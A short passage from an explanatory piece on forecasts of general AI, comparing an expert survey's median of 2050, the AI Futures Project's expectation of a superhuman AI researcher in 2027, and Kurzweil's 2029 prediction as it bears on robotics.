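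Forecasts based on other definitions are much later. In a survey of experts in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined general AI as better than a top-tenth professional at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. Lee reports a median date of 2050. The experts answered before the rapid progress of the autumn, and a definition that includes cost is harder to meet. At the other extreme, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

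*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the stronger form of Kurzweil's 2029 prediction, that a machine will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". Taken literally, this includes plumbing, nursing and surgery. The best general-purpose models still fail most tasks when they control robots, so the prediction will probably fail in this form unless robotics improves far faster than it has so far. That could happen if AI takes over AI research in 2027 and then works on robots for two years.
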